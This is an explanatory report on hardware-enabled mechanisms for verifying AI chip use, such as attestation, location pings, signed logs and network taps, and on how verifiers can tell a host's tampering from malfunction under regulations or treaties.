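# Telling tampering from malfunction in hardware-enabled mechanisms for verifying AI chip use

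## What the mechanisms do and why their signals are ambiguous

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into or attached to AI chips and servers that report, prove or limit what the hardware does. Companies train the most capable AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy code or data. Researchers have therefore proposed using the chips to check whether a company obeys a regulation or a state keeps an agreement with a rival. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the goal as trustworthy statements about "who is running what, where, and how much". A failed chip check, a gap in a log or a broken seal warns inspectors of a possible problem, but either cheating or an ordinary fault can cause any of these.

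The host owns or runs the monitored chips (technical papers call it the prover), and the verifier checks whether the host keeps to the rules. Under a national regulation, the host might be a cloud company and the verifier a government agency. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the hardest case. It assumes that the host is a government in league with all of its domestic companies, and that the verifier is a rival government in the same position. The host may want to train a forbidden model in secret, so the verifier is reluctant to believe anything it cannot check for itself. The verifier may want to steal the host's code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), so the host wants to reveal as little as possible.

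### Logs, limits and locks

Most of the proposals fall into three families, and the simplest keeps records. Suppose a rule obliges companies to report any model they train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as a US executive order did until January 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could supply the count. A meter on the chip tracks clock cycles or some other measure of work, and the chip signs each reading with a private cryptographic key. The verifier receives the matching public key beforehand and can use it to confirm that the reading came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way.

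The reading is only as reliable as the software that runs the meter. Attestation is used to check that software. The chip signs a statement of its identity and of the firmware and settings it is running, and the verifier compares this statement with a reference measurement, the approved fingerprint of that firmware.

Records can also come from outside the chip. An agreement of the kind discussed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would let hosts run existing models (inference) but forbid large-scale training. To check compliance, Cankaya would put taps on the data centre's network cables. Each tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the passing traffic, and sends only the hash to the verifier. The host keeps the data, but the hash commits the host to it, because altered data would produce a different hash. Later the verifier picks hashes at random and demands the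 data behind them. The host feeds that data into a sealed-off evaluation environment inside its own facility, where each side's computers rerun the work and release a minimal verdict.

Other mechanisms enforce a limit directly. A rule might forbid linking more than a set number of chips into one training cluster without permission. In one version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it connects to and blocks connections beyond the cap. In another version, a regulator issues a licence, which is a digital key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it slows down or stops until the operator installs a new licence. Serial numbers in the licence prevent the operator from using it twice or on a second chip. Location checks, the subject of the US Chip Security Act, could trigger similar limits. With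 these mechanisms, the warning signal is that the chip itself locks or drops a connection.

None of this is worth much if the host can open the server and rewire the meter or copy the key, so the remaining family protects the hardware physically. The rule here could be that nobody opens a monitored server between two inspections. Seals, sensor meshes and sealed enclosures would check it. Writers on the subject use four similar words for such protections, and O'Gara and colleagues separate them as follows:

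- *Tamper-proof* hardware is impossible to tamper with, given the skills and budget of any attacker who matters.
- *Tamper-resistant* hardware puts the cost of an attack beyond some of those attackers but not all.
- *Tamper-evident* hardware does not stop an attack, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see afterwards that one took place.
- *Tamper-responsive* hardware (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") senses an intrusion and reacts, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip.

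Which of these an agreement should require is debated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues for tamper-evident hardware, on the model of nuclear inspection. A state with a good laboratory can cut open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, but it cannot plausibly do this to thousands of chips one by one. On this view, it is enough that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the whole scheme depend on the inspector's ability to tell the traces of an attack from wear and accident.

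### What exists in late 2026

Parts of each family are already on sale, mostly built for other purposes. Nvidia's H100 chip, now several generations old, carries keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon, checks its firmware's signature when it starts, and can produce attestations. These features are part of what Nvidia calls confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the owner of the machine. On the H100 this protection covered a single chip, but Nvidia now advertises it across a full rack of 72 processors in its Vera Rubin system, which is in production. Licensing also has a commercial precedent, since Intel sells processors with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. Some hardware security modules, the specialised boxes that banks and others use to store cryptographic keys, erase those keys when someone breaks in.

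Verifying a treaty would require more of these products than they were designed for. Confidential computing is designed to protect against network attackers and prying cloud operators. Under a treaty, the suspect is the chip's owner, who has physical access and ample time. FIPS 140-3, the main US standard for tamper resistance, was also not designed with nation-state attackers explicitly in scope, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Much of the research on physical protection deals with smart cards and other small devices that produce little heat. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must release that heat without creating an opening for an attacker.

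Network taps for verifying a treaty are at the prototype stage. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use ordinary taps, and Cankaya believes off-the-shelf parts would in principle be enough for a treaty version. But nobody has yet put the full design, with its mutually distrustful processors, through engineering validation and red-teaming.

Most of the other mechanisms exist only as proposals. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and found that those a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and built-in off-switches all lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take 4 more years before enough chips in use contained them. *Verification for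 International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment for data centres: verification is possible there within a few years if governments make a serious effort, partly because purpose-built monitoring devices could be installed beside existing chips.

No international agreement relies on these mechanisms yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither commitment, as reported, involves monitoring chips. Days later Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of mostly Chinese and Western scholars,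 surveyed the two countries' options in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) and concluded that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

### One signal, eight possible causes

Suppose a verifier picks one hash from a network tap and asks the host for the data behind it, but the file the host hands over does not produce that hash. The mismatch has at least eight possible causes.

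| Cause | How it could produce the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Random fault | A cosmic ray flips one bit of the stored file. |
| Design bug | The software that reassembles the traffic mishandles a rare type of packet. |
| Manufacturing defect | A flawed chip in the tap gets some hashes wrong. |
| Operator error | A technician restores the wrong backup. |
| Environment | Overheating or a power cut corrupts a disk. |
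| Tampering by the host | The host has replaced the record of a secret training run with an invented one. |
| Action by the verifier | The verifier's own equipment gives a wrong answer on purpose. |
| Sabotage by a third party | Another state, or an insider working for one, alters the file to wreck the agreement. |

The top five are innocent faults. The other three are interference, meaning a deliberate act by anyone that affects the mechanism. Only one of them is cheating by the host. A warning is an ambiguous signal if either an innocent fault or interference could have caused it.

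Cankaya gives a concrete motive for the verifier to stage failures, which is to extract the host's secrets. The host lets only an agreed verdict leave the evaluation environment. But a device inside that fails on command can still leak information, because people outside can see whether a verdict arrived. Each staged failure passes out one bit. A verifier that wanted a pretext to leave the agreement would also have a motive.

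The categories also overlap. Ansari considers the most serious threat from a state to be a backdoor inserted during design or production, where it spreads through an entire batch of chips. An engineer who found one might well mistake it for a bug or a manufacturing defect. Similarly, a host could neglect the cooling in one room and blame the environment for any resulting failures.

Better sensors would help only up to a point, because they measure the effects of an attack, not the intention behind it. The type of enclosure that O'Gara and colleagues discuss monitors electrical properties such as resistance and capacitance, which change when someone drills into the enclosure and presumably also when a solder joint cracks. Chips in large clusters also fail often enough that operators have to replace them regularly, and a replacement looks like a smuggled addition to a mechanism that checks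 for unfamiliar chips. Because the host insists on confidentiality, the verifier receives only a hash or a one-line verdict, which contains few clues about what went wrong.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms, even if rare for any one chip, could become a real operational problem in a cluster of thousands. In a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips that each raised one false alarm every ten years, there would be about 27 false alarms a day. How much a single alarm tells a verifier therefore depends on the false alarm rate, meaning how often a mechanism gives a warning when nobody has interfered. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which tested a power-based monitor on one chip, likewise says that a verifier has to interpret each alarm in light of how many false alarms to expect.

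### Who benefits from the doubt

How much the ambiguity matters depends on who the host is. O'Gara and colleagues use a three-level scale from Aarne and colleagues (2024). In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. A covert adversary will spend substantial sums to defeat a mechanism but still wants to avoid being caught. An open adversary spends even more and does not care who finds out. The scale measures willingness to be caught, which is separate from wealth or skill, so a superpower can be a covert adversary if it wants to stay in the agreement.

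Ambiguous signals mainly help the covert adversary. An open adversary doesn't need an excuse, and a minimal one will rarely spend the resources on an attack that could pass as a fault. Cankaya builds the MIRI design around the covert case because such an adversary should be easy to deter. The verifier needs to catch it only once, and cheating isn't worthwhile when the risk and consequences of exposure outweigh the gain. If a share *p* of the host's records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of records false, 300 checks find one about 95% of the time, however large the data centre.

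That calculation assumes that a mismatch means cheating. But if ordinary faults cause 1% of an honest host's records not to match, 300 checks of that host will also find at least one mismatch about 95% of the time, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of cheating.

Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a covert adversary knows it can dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, but that false positives will soon cause the agreement to collapse if the verifier treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, where governments escalated on ambiguous technical indicators.

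*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that mutual verification may fail, even when nobody cheats, if states think it likely enough that a rival could subvert the monitoring. They could then demand to see everything the chips run. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then give up the income from running AI models.

Cankaya wants thorough testing before deployment, to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them, and a procedure that host and verifier agree on in advance. The procedure would escalate through levels of disclosure and investigation until it attributed the anomaly to either technical error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the procedure in the working paper, treating the meaning of "investigation" as partly political and out of scope. Instead, he asks readers which procedure would satisfy both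 sides, given lessons from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under the paper's rules, a host whose data does not match the hash fails the challenge outright. This is in tension with Cankaya's use of a failed hash as an example of an anomaly that a cosmic ray could cause.

The requirement that every investigation end in an attribution is hard to meet. A cosmic ray can flip a bit without damaging the chip, so there may be nothing left to examine, and an investigation can fail to find a cause even when both sides are honest. An agreement would also need a rule for that outcome.

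## Failed attestations and late location checks

Cloud customers already run attestations on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* sorts the errors into seven classes, including corrupted reports, expired certificates and lost network connections. Nvidia wrote the guide for customers who want their machines to pass, so most entries end with advice to retry, update something or report the problem. A verifier would see the same errors but could not assume that the customer was honest.

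### Seven steps to a verdict

Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units). A full attestation of one runs as follows:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Some devices add a layer. On Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processors, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the hardware generates further certificates at each start, and the key behind the last of them does the signing.
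2. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number of 32 bytes. The chip has to build it into its report, so the host cannot send a recording from last month, when the chip still ran approved firmware.
3. The chip gathers its measurements. These are hashes that depend on its start-up firmware (the VBIOS), its driver and its settings.
4. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce and returns the report.
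5. The verifier checks the signature and then the chip's chain of five certificates, which has to lead back to Nvidia. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier fetches the reference measurements for the driver and firmware versions in the report and compares the two sets. Nvidia signs these reference files too, in a format that Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes for the Hopper and Blackwell generations of chips.
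7. The software produces a verdict, which consists of an overall true or false and a separate result for each check. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists about thirty such fields.

Most of the innocent causes in the table below come from Nvidia's lists. The hostile causes are things a cheating host might do that would produce the same error.

| Failure | Innocent causes | Hostile causes | What a verifier can conclude |
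|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | Driver not loaded, network fault, overloaded server | Host has unplugged, moved or replaced the chip | Very little, unless the silence lasts |
| Wrong nonce | Software bug, two requests mixed up | Host replays an old report | More if the nonce is one the verifier used before |
| Bad signature | Data corrupted on the way, bug in the chip | Host edited the report, or the chip is a counterfeit without a genuine key | Little from one failure; repeated failures make a transmission error unlikely |
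| Expired certificate | Nobody updated the firmware or replaced the device | Host keeps old firmware because it has a useful flaw | The date is certain, the motive is not |
| Revoked certificate | Manufacturer withdrew a faulty version | Someone stole the key | The manufacturer acted; the reason matters |
| No reference file | Firmware newer than the list, file service down | Host runs unapproved firmware | Nothing yet, because no comparison took place |
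| Measurements differ | Debugging mode, repair, unlisted update | Host altered the firmware or the chip | The chip is not in an approved state |

Several of these failures occur before anything is compared. When Nvidia's remote service hits an error, it returns a code and an empty set of results. Intel's own attestation service forwards GPU reports to Nvidia's, and Intel warns that the customer gets no verdict if Nvidia's service is slow or down. The nonce can also expire if the delay is long enough. The verifier may be unable to tell an overloaded server from an unplugged chip.

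A secret government data centre may have no internet connection, which would prevent the revocation check and the download of reference files from running in the normal way. The two sides could keep local copies of the revocation data and reference files, but these go out of date, and a chip with properly updated firmware then fails attestation when it is checked against an old copy.

Revocation raises a different problem, because the certificate's issuer controls it and the chip's owner cannot prevent it. In an agreement between the United States and China, an American company could make Chinese-owned chips fail attestation. Nvidia's output helps by including the reason for a revocation and a warning if the certificate is only on hold, but Nvidia still supplies the reason.

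If the signature is valid, a difference in measurements is the most informative failure. It shows that a holder of the chip's key reported a state that is not on the approved list, but not how the chip got into that state. Nvidia's explanations range from incorrect settings to "harmful activity in the device". Nvidia advises resetting the chip, reloading the driver and running the attestation again, and no longer using the system if the failure persists. A verifier would have reason to hesitate before following that advice, because a reset clears the chip's working memory, including any unauthorised code held there.

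The list of differences also explains little. Entries in Nvidia's example file have names such as "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1", each with a hash. A developer had to ask on Nvidia's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* Version 1.0 of the remote service's output gives the positions of the mismatches with the expected and actual values, but the field lists for versions 2.0 and 3.0 contain no such entry. This matters little to a customer, but an inspector trying to tell a changed setting from changed code would need that detail and a key to what each position stands for.

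### The repair that looked like tampering

The best documented false alarm of this kind came from Nvidia's own repair of faulty Hopper GPUs. When part of a GPU's memory develops a fault, Nvidia avoids replacing the whole chip by programming hardware fuses that permanently switch off the faulty memory channel. The chip then works normally, but its measurements change. Drivers older than r550.127.05 did not accept this change as legitimate, so repaired chips that nobody had tampered with failed attestation with a measurement mismatch.

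In an advisory, Nvidia lists five affected driver versions, recommends upgrading, and suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams as proof that nobody had broken in.

That works when everybody trusts Nvidia, but a rival government might not, and a host that had altered its chips could point to the same advisory. This excuse can be tested. A chip that fails only because of the repair should pass once it has the newer driver. If a chip still fails with that driver, the repair described in the advisory doesn't explain the failure. Nvidia should also have a record of the diagnostic session in which the repair took place.

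Innocent explanations are therefore worth much more when they predict something a verifier can check. "It must have been a glitch" predicts nothing.

### Ordinary updates

Software updates are much more frequent than memory repairs, and they can cause a server to fail attestation. Keylime, for example, is an open-source system that continuously attests running servers. A program on the monitored server records hashes of the files the server uses, a security chip signs the record, and a separate computer compares the hashes with an allowlist of approved hashes. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, any measured file that does not match the allowlist puts the machine into a failed state.

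Ruffin and colleagues tested the attestation system Keylime in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025). Unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail on machines that nobody had attacked, as Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues recount in *PRA-TLS* (2026). Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let an attacker change a machine without setting off any alarm.

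The remedy was to generate the policy dynamically, so the list of approved files keeps up with the updates. Sasaki and colleagues accept that this mitigates the problems but point out that it still depends on continuous online monitoring.

The experiment used ordinary servers, so it provides little evidence of how often a GPU would raise a false alarm. But any scheme that compares software with a fixed list will fail whenever the software changes before the list does. A company can mostly fix this with automation, since the same people control the updates and the list. Under a treaty, different people would control them. The host would want to install a security patch the day it appears, but the verifier would want to examine it first, because an update is also a good way to smuggle in forbidden code. If the verifier takes two weeks over each patch, the host must either run vulnerable software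 for that long or fail its attestations.

### Valid attestations that prove too little

The opposite error is an attestation that passes when it should not. The cryptographic checks can show only that someone with the right private key signed the right nonce and an approved set of measurements. If the host has copied the key out of the chip, it can write any measurements and sign them on another computer, and every check in the table will succeed.

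In 2025 several academic groups showed that an attacker with physical access could defeat the protections of widely used secure processors, in some cases extracting the keys that sign attestations. A host under a treaty would have that access. A verifier that treats failures as suspicious and passes as reassuring will therefore do worst against its most capable opponents. A pass is strong evidence only to the extent that other evidence, such as an intact seal, shows that the key never left the chip.

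Even if the key is safe, attestation covers only what the chip measures. Sasaki and colleagues describe how a malicious program can call a legitimate protected program, whose attestation stays valid because it doesn't measure the caller. An approved GPU driver would likewise pass attestation whether the training job it runs is permitted or forbidden.

A flaw in the signature method itself would be a more general threat. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

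The statement does not show that attestation signatures are broken. It does not identify signatures as the problem, and a weakness on paper can be far from a practical forgery. But the reassurance about the post-quantum standards does not cover everything Nvidia uses. The example reference file in Nvidia's guide is signed with ECDSA, an older elliptic-curve method that is not one of those standards. If ECDSA were affected badly enough, an attacker could work out a private key from the public one without touching the chip, then forge reports or a reference file that lists altered firmware as approved.

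Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography standards to the first half of 2027. If chip makers follow, the change will cause some attestations to fail. Some verifiers will still have the old root certificate, machines that were off during the change will come back with revoked certificates, and the firmware that adds the new cryptography will alter the measurements. Chips with keys fused into the silicon, such as the H100, will be the hardest to switch because a software update can't change those keys. For a few months verifiers would see many innocent failures, and a cheat would most want to swap a chip then because the resulting failure would be harder to notice.

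### What a timed reply proves

Attestation can establish which chip answered but not where it is. To check location, the verifier sends the nonce from a landmark, a server in a known place, and measures how long the signed reply takes.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A reply in 2 ms proves that the chip is within 200 km, while a reply in 20 ms proves only that it is within 2,000 km. The slower reply could come from a chip that far away or from a nearby chip on a congested line.

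The host can slow a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is close to proof that the chip is near the verifier. A slow reply is ambiguous because the chip may be far away or something may have delayed the reply.

The distance that a fast reply proves depends on a few assumptions. Radio waves in air travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so if the host has its own microwave link, a cautious verifier should treat a 2 ms round trip as proof only that the chip is within 300 km of the landmark. The chip also needs time to compute its signature. If the verifier subtracts 1 ms for this and the host signs faster, the chip can be up to 100 km farther away than the verifier calculates. The method also assumes that the key is still inside the chip. A host with a copied key can leave a small computer beside the landmark to answer the pings while the chip runs in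 another country.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares timed pings with other methods. GPS is usually accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, but an attacker can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. Timed pings are accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 km but are much harder to fake. The paper warns about dark fibre, which is private cable without the congestion and detours of the public internet. A method that estimates distance from typical internet delays would make a chip on such a cable seem closer than it is. The 200 km limit still holds there because it is based on the speed of light.

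This imprecision matters more for some rules than for others. Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Singapore, and the regulator wants to know that they are not in China. The southern tip of Hainan, a Chinese island province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. If the chips reply to a Singapore landmark in clearly less than 20 ms, they are not in China, though the reply time doesn't show which building in Singapore or Malaysia they are in. IAPS treats this narrower anti-smuggling problem separately from locating any chip anywhere, and thinks location checks for it will be ready much sooner. Pings would do little to help verify a treaty that limited what happens in one declared building.

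Repeating the pings removes some of the doubt about why a reply was slow. Congestion varies, so a few hundred pings on a busy line will probably include some quick replies, whereas a chip 2,000 km away can never reply in 2 ms. Measuring from several landmarks also helps. A fault in the data centre's own connection delays replies to all of them, while a chip that has moved will usually be nearer to some landmarks than before. For example, a chip declared to be in Singapore cannot be there if it replies to a landmark in Hong Kong within 3 ms.

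A permanent change in the cable route is harder to tell from a chip being moved, because it adds delay to every ping. IAPS says that if a chip's established response time suddenly grows or shrinks, the chip may have moved or the data centre's connectivity may have changed, so regulators should treat the change as a reason to investigate further.

### Leads for inspectors

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reached a similar view in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged location methods by their accuracy and security, and by whether regulators can verify the result and repeat the check. They found timed pings and physical inspections the most feasible, and rated inspections by post or video, inventory tools and other kinds of geolocation below pings. Pings also cost less than physical inspections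 and scale better to large numbers of chips.

CSET recommends combining a central ping system, which produces leads, with inspectors who follow them up in person. It expects this to help enforcement and raise smugglers' costs, but also writes that the mechanisms have "significant shortcomings" which have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles for the best accuracy. By the arithmetic above, a signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles of fibre and back, so even a small unexplained delay causes a much larger error.

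IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET also wants more institutions to support the location checks. One body would track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, which would prevent false alarms from legitimate resales that nobody reported to the right office. A certified third party would run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

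On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their locations from server data and response times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also plans on-site checks, as Udinmwen reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026), so the scheme has the same two parts that CSET recommends.

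### The Chip Security Act

A US law may soon require something similar. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track advanced AI chips after export, either by checking the chips' locations or by monitoring inventories. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

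It is disputed whether chip makers can do what the Act asks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

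Nvidia's later announcement makes Foster's account more believable, at least for the simple part, since a company that measures response times on 100,000 GPUs can evidently send pings. The harder part is meeting the bill's standard. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, under which Commerce would have to require, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". A fast reply can meet that standard for a chip that is where it should be, but a slow or missing reply cannot show that a chip was diverted. The industry's doubts are more reasonable about proving diversion, although the bill requires only what is practicable with feasible techniques.

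The committee's version also lets Commerce choose the mechanism. Pings are one option, but periodic audits at the customer's site would count too, so Commerce could satisfy the Act without adding any feature to a chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can remove the evidence beforehand. The same objection applies to inspections that follow a suspicious ping. If the owner gets two weeks' notice, a smuggled chip may be back in its declared rack when the inspector arrives, replying in 2 ms, and the earlier slow replies will look like network congestion.

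## Missing logs and records that do not match

An attestation or a ping gives information about a chip at one moment. A limit on training covers months of work, so the verifier also needs a record of what the chips did between checks. The host keeps most of that record on its own disks, so files may be missing because a disk failed or because the host deleted them to hide cheating.

### A log that is hard to alter

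Suppose a chip's operation meter writes one signed entry an hour. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry and the next number from a counter that can only go up. The hashes link the entries into a hash chain, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next.

The counter has to be stored where the host cannot turn it back. Some chips already protect their firmware in this way. They accept only firmware with a version number above a value in the chip's secure memory, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG).

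Anyone who held the signing key could still rewrite an entry and all the entries after it. The host therefore gives the verifier the newest hash at agreed times as a commitment. The verifier cannot read the log from this hash, but can later use it to check whether any entries made before that point have changed.

A device can also stop reporting. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" message, and that someone investigate any chip that misses one. They suggest this for enclosures that erase a chip's keys after a break-in, where the verifier needs to learn of the break-in. The message would need a signature and a fresh counter value so that the host cannot replay an old message.

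Here is a short log with a gap. Real hashes are much longer than two characters.

| Counter | Operations (in 10¹⁸) | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1.5 | c2 | 9f |
| 502 | 1.6 | 9f | 41 |
| 503 | missing | missing | missing |
| 504 | 1.4 | e7 | b0 |
| 505 | 1.5 | b0 | 5d |

Entry 504 contains e7, the hash of entry 503, so entry 503 must have existed when the chip wrote entry 504. It disappeared later, either because a disk failed or the host deleted it. If the host finds a copy in a backup, the verifier can check that it hashes to e7. The host cannot feasibly invent a different entry with the same hash.

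If entry 504 contained 41 instead, it would link directly to entry 502, which would mean the chip never completed entry 503. This happens if the power is cut after the counter goes up but before the chip saves the entry. A backup would not help, because the chip never saved the entry. Recording a running total instead of an hourly count would help, because the verifier could then subtract the total in entry 502 from the total in entry 504 and lose very little information.

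| Anomaly | What the verifier can infer | Could a power cut or storage failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | If the next entry contains its hash, it existed and someone or something removed it. If not, the chip never completed it. | Yes. Storage failures destroy completed entries, and power cuts interrupt new ones. |
| Repeated counter value | If the entries are identical, one arrived twice. If they differ, the counter went back or someone has copied the key. | A power cut could, if the chip signs an entry before it saves the new counter value. |
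| Altered entry | The content no longer fits the next entry or the commitment. | A failing disk can garble an entry, but it cannot produce a valid signature for the new content. |
| Silent device | The device was working when it sent its last message. | Yes, and so could a broken cable. |

When a silent device comes back online, its counter helps explain the silence. If a device that logs hourly lost its network connection for 40 hours, it should return with 40 new entries. If it lost power, its counter should resume at the next number after its last message. But a host that disabled the meter and kept the chip running would leave the same trace as a power cut.

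### Fingerprints of network traffic

Network taps produce a second record that doesn't depend on the chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, place them on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap sends its hashes through a glass splitter that divides the light between host and verifier, so both receive the same hashes at practically the same moment and each can record the time.

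The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it can discover a defective tap within minutes. It would therefore have difficulty blaming the tap at an audit two years later.

If the hashes stop arriving, the verifier notices. A host might intercept some of them and blame a faulty connection, so Cankaya suggests that the taps also sign a summary hash covering all earlier ones. The verifier could then tell from a later summary that some were missing. Petrie and Aarne propose something similar for traffic between chips, but warn that the scheme has to handle dropped packets sensibly, because otherwise one lost packet could make a record look wrong when nobody had tampered with it.

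The host has to keep the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. It could save space by regenerating the data on demand, but an operating system may divide the same data into packets differently each time. The hashes would then differ even though the content had not changed. Cankaya mentions custom network software that avoids this.

### Three ways an audit can stop

When the verifier challenges some hashes, the host has to supply a description of the data and the settings needed to rerun the work, as well as the data. Cankaya's evaluation environment contains at least three computers: the host trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each computer works through the same steps:

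1. It checks the data against the hashes.
2. It reruns the work and compares the result with the record.
3. It checks whether the rules allowed the work.

The audit stops early if data are missing or do not match their hash, if a rerun gives a different result, or if the computers reach different verdicts. Under Cankaya's rules, the host fails the challenge outright only when data are missing or do not match. The other two outcomes lead to an investigation.

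The strict rule makes sense because the host controls the data. The host could check each hash on the day the tap produced it and keep a second copy of the data elsewhere in case a disk fails. A second copy also solves most of the cosmic-ray problem, since a flipped bit in one copy leaves the other intact, although a software bug could still corrupt both. If the verifier accepted "we lost it" as an excuse, a cheating host would delete the files that proved the cheating and claim to have lost them. Under the strict rule, nobody has to show that the host acted on purpose.

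A rerun that gives a different result is harder to judge. Cankaya lists three explanations: the host declared the wrong settings, the equipment had a technical problem, or the work was not what the host claimed. The host doesn't control the verifier's computer, so failing the host automatically could punish it for someone else's fault.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends repeating any computation that shows a large discrepancy, because hardware errors are rare. This works if the error occurred during the rerun. But if a defective chip produced a wrong number in the original work without raising an error (silent data corruption), every correct rerun will produce a result that doesn't match the record.

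When the computers produce different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement reveals little about what the host did. The verifier could also cause a disagreement on purpose to leak information, and the host could cause one to block an unfavourable verdict. Cankaya's design releases nothing when this happens and would have the parties agree on a maximum rate of such failures. The third party's computer could help investigators decide which machine to examine first.

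### Why honest reruns differ

Computers store the numbers in AI models with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the answer. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1000, it gets 1004 and rounds that to 1000. Adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 plus 8 rounds to 1010.

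A GPU splits long sums among many small processing units, and the split can vary. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects which calculation routine the software uses. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

New software versions also bring new routines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports differences of 1–5% in a model's internal values between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software, but none between versions 12.8 and 12.9.

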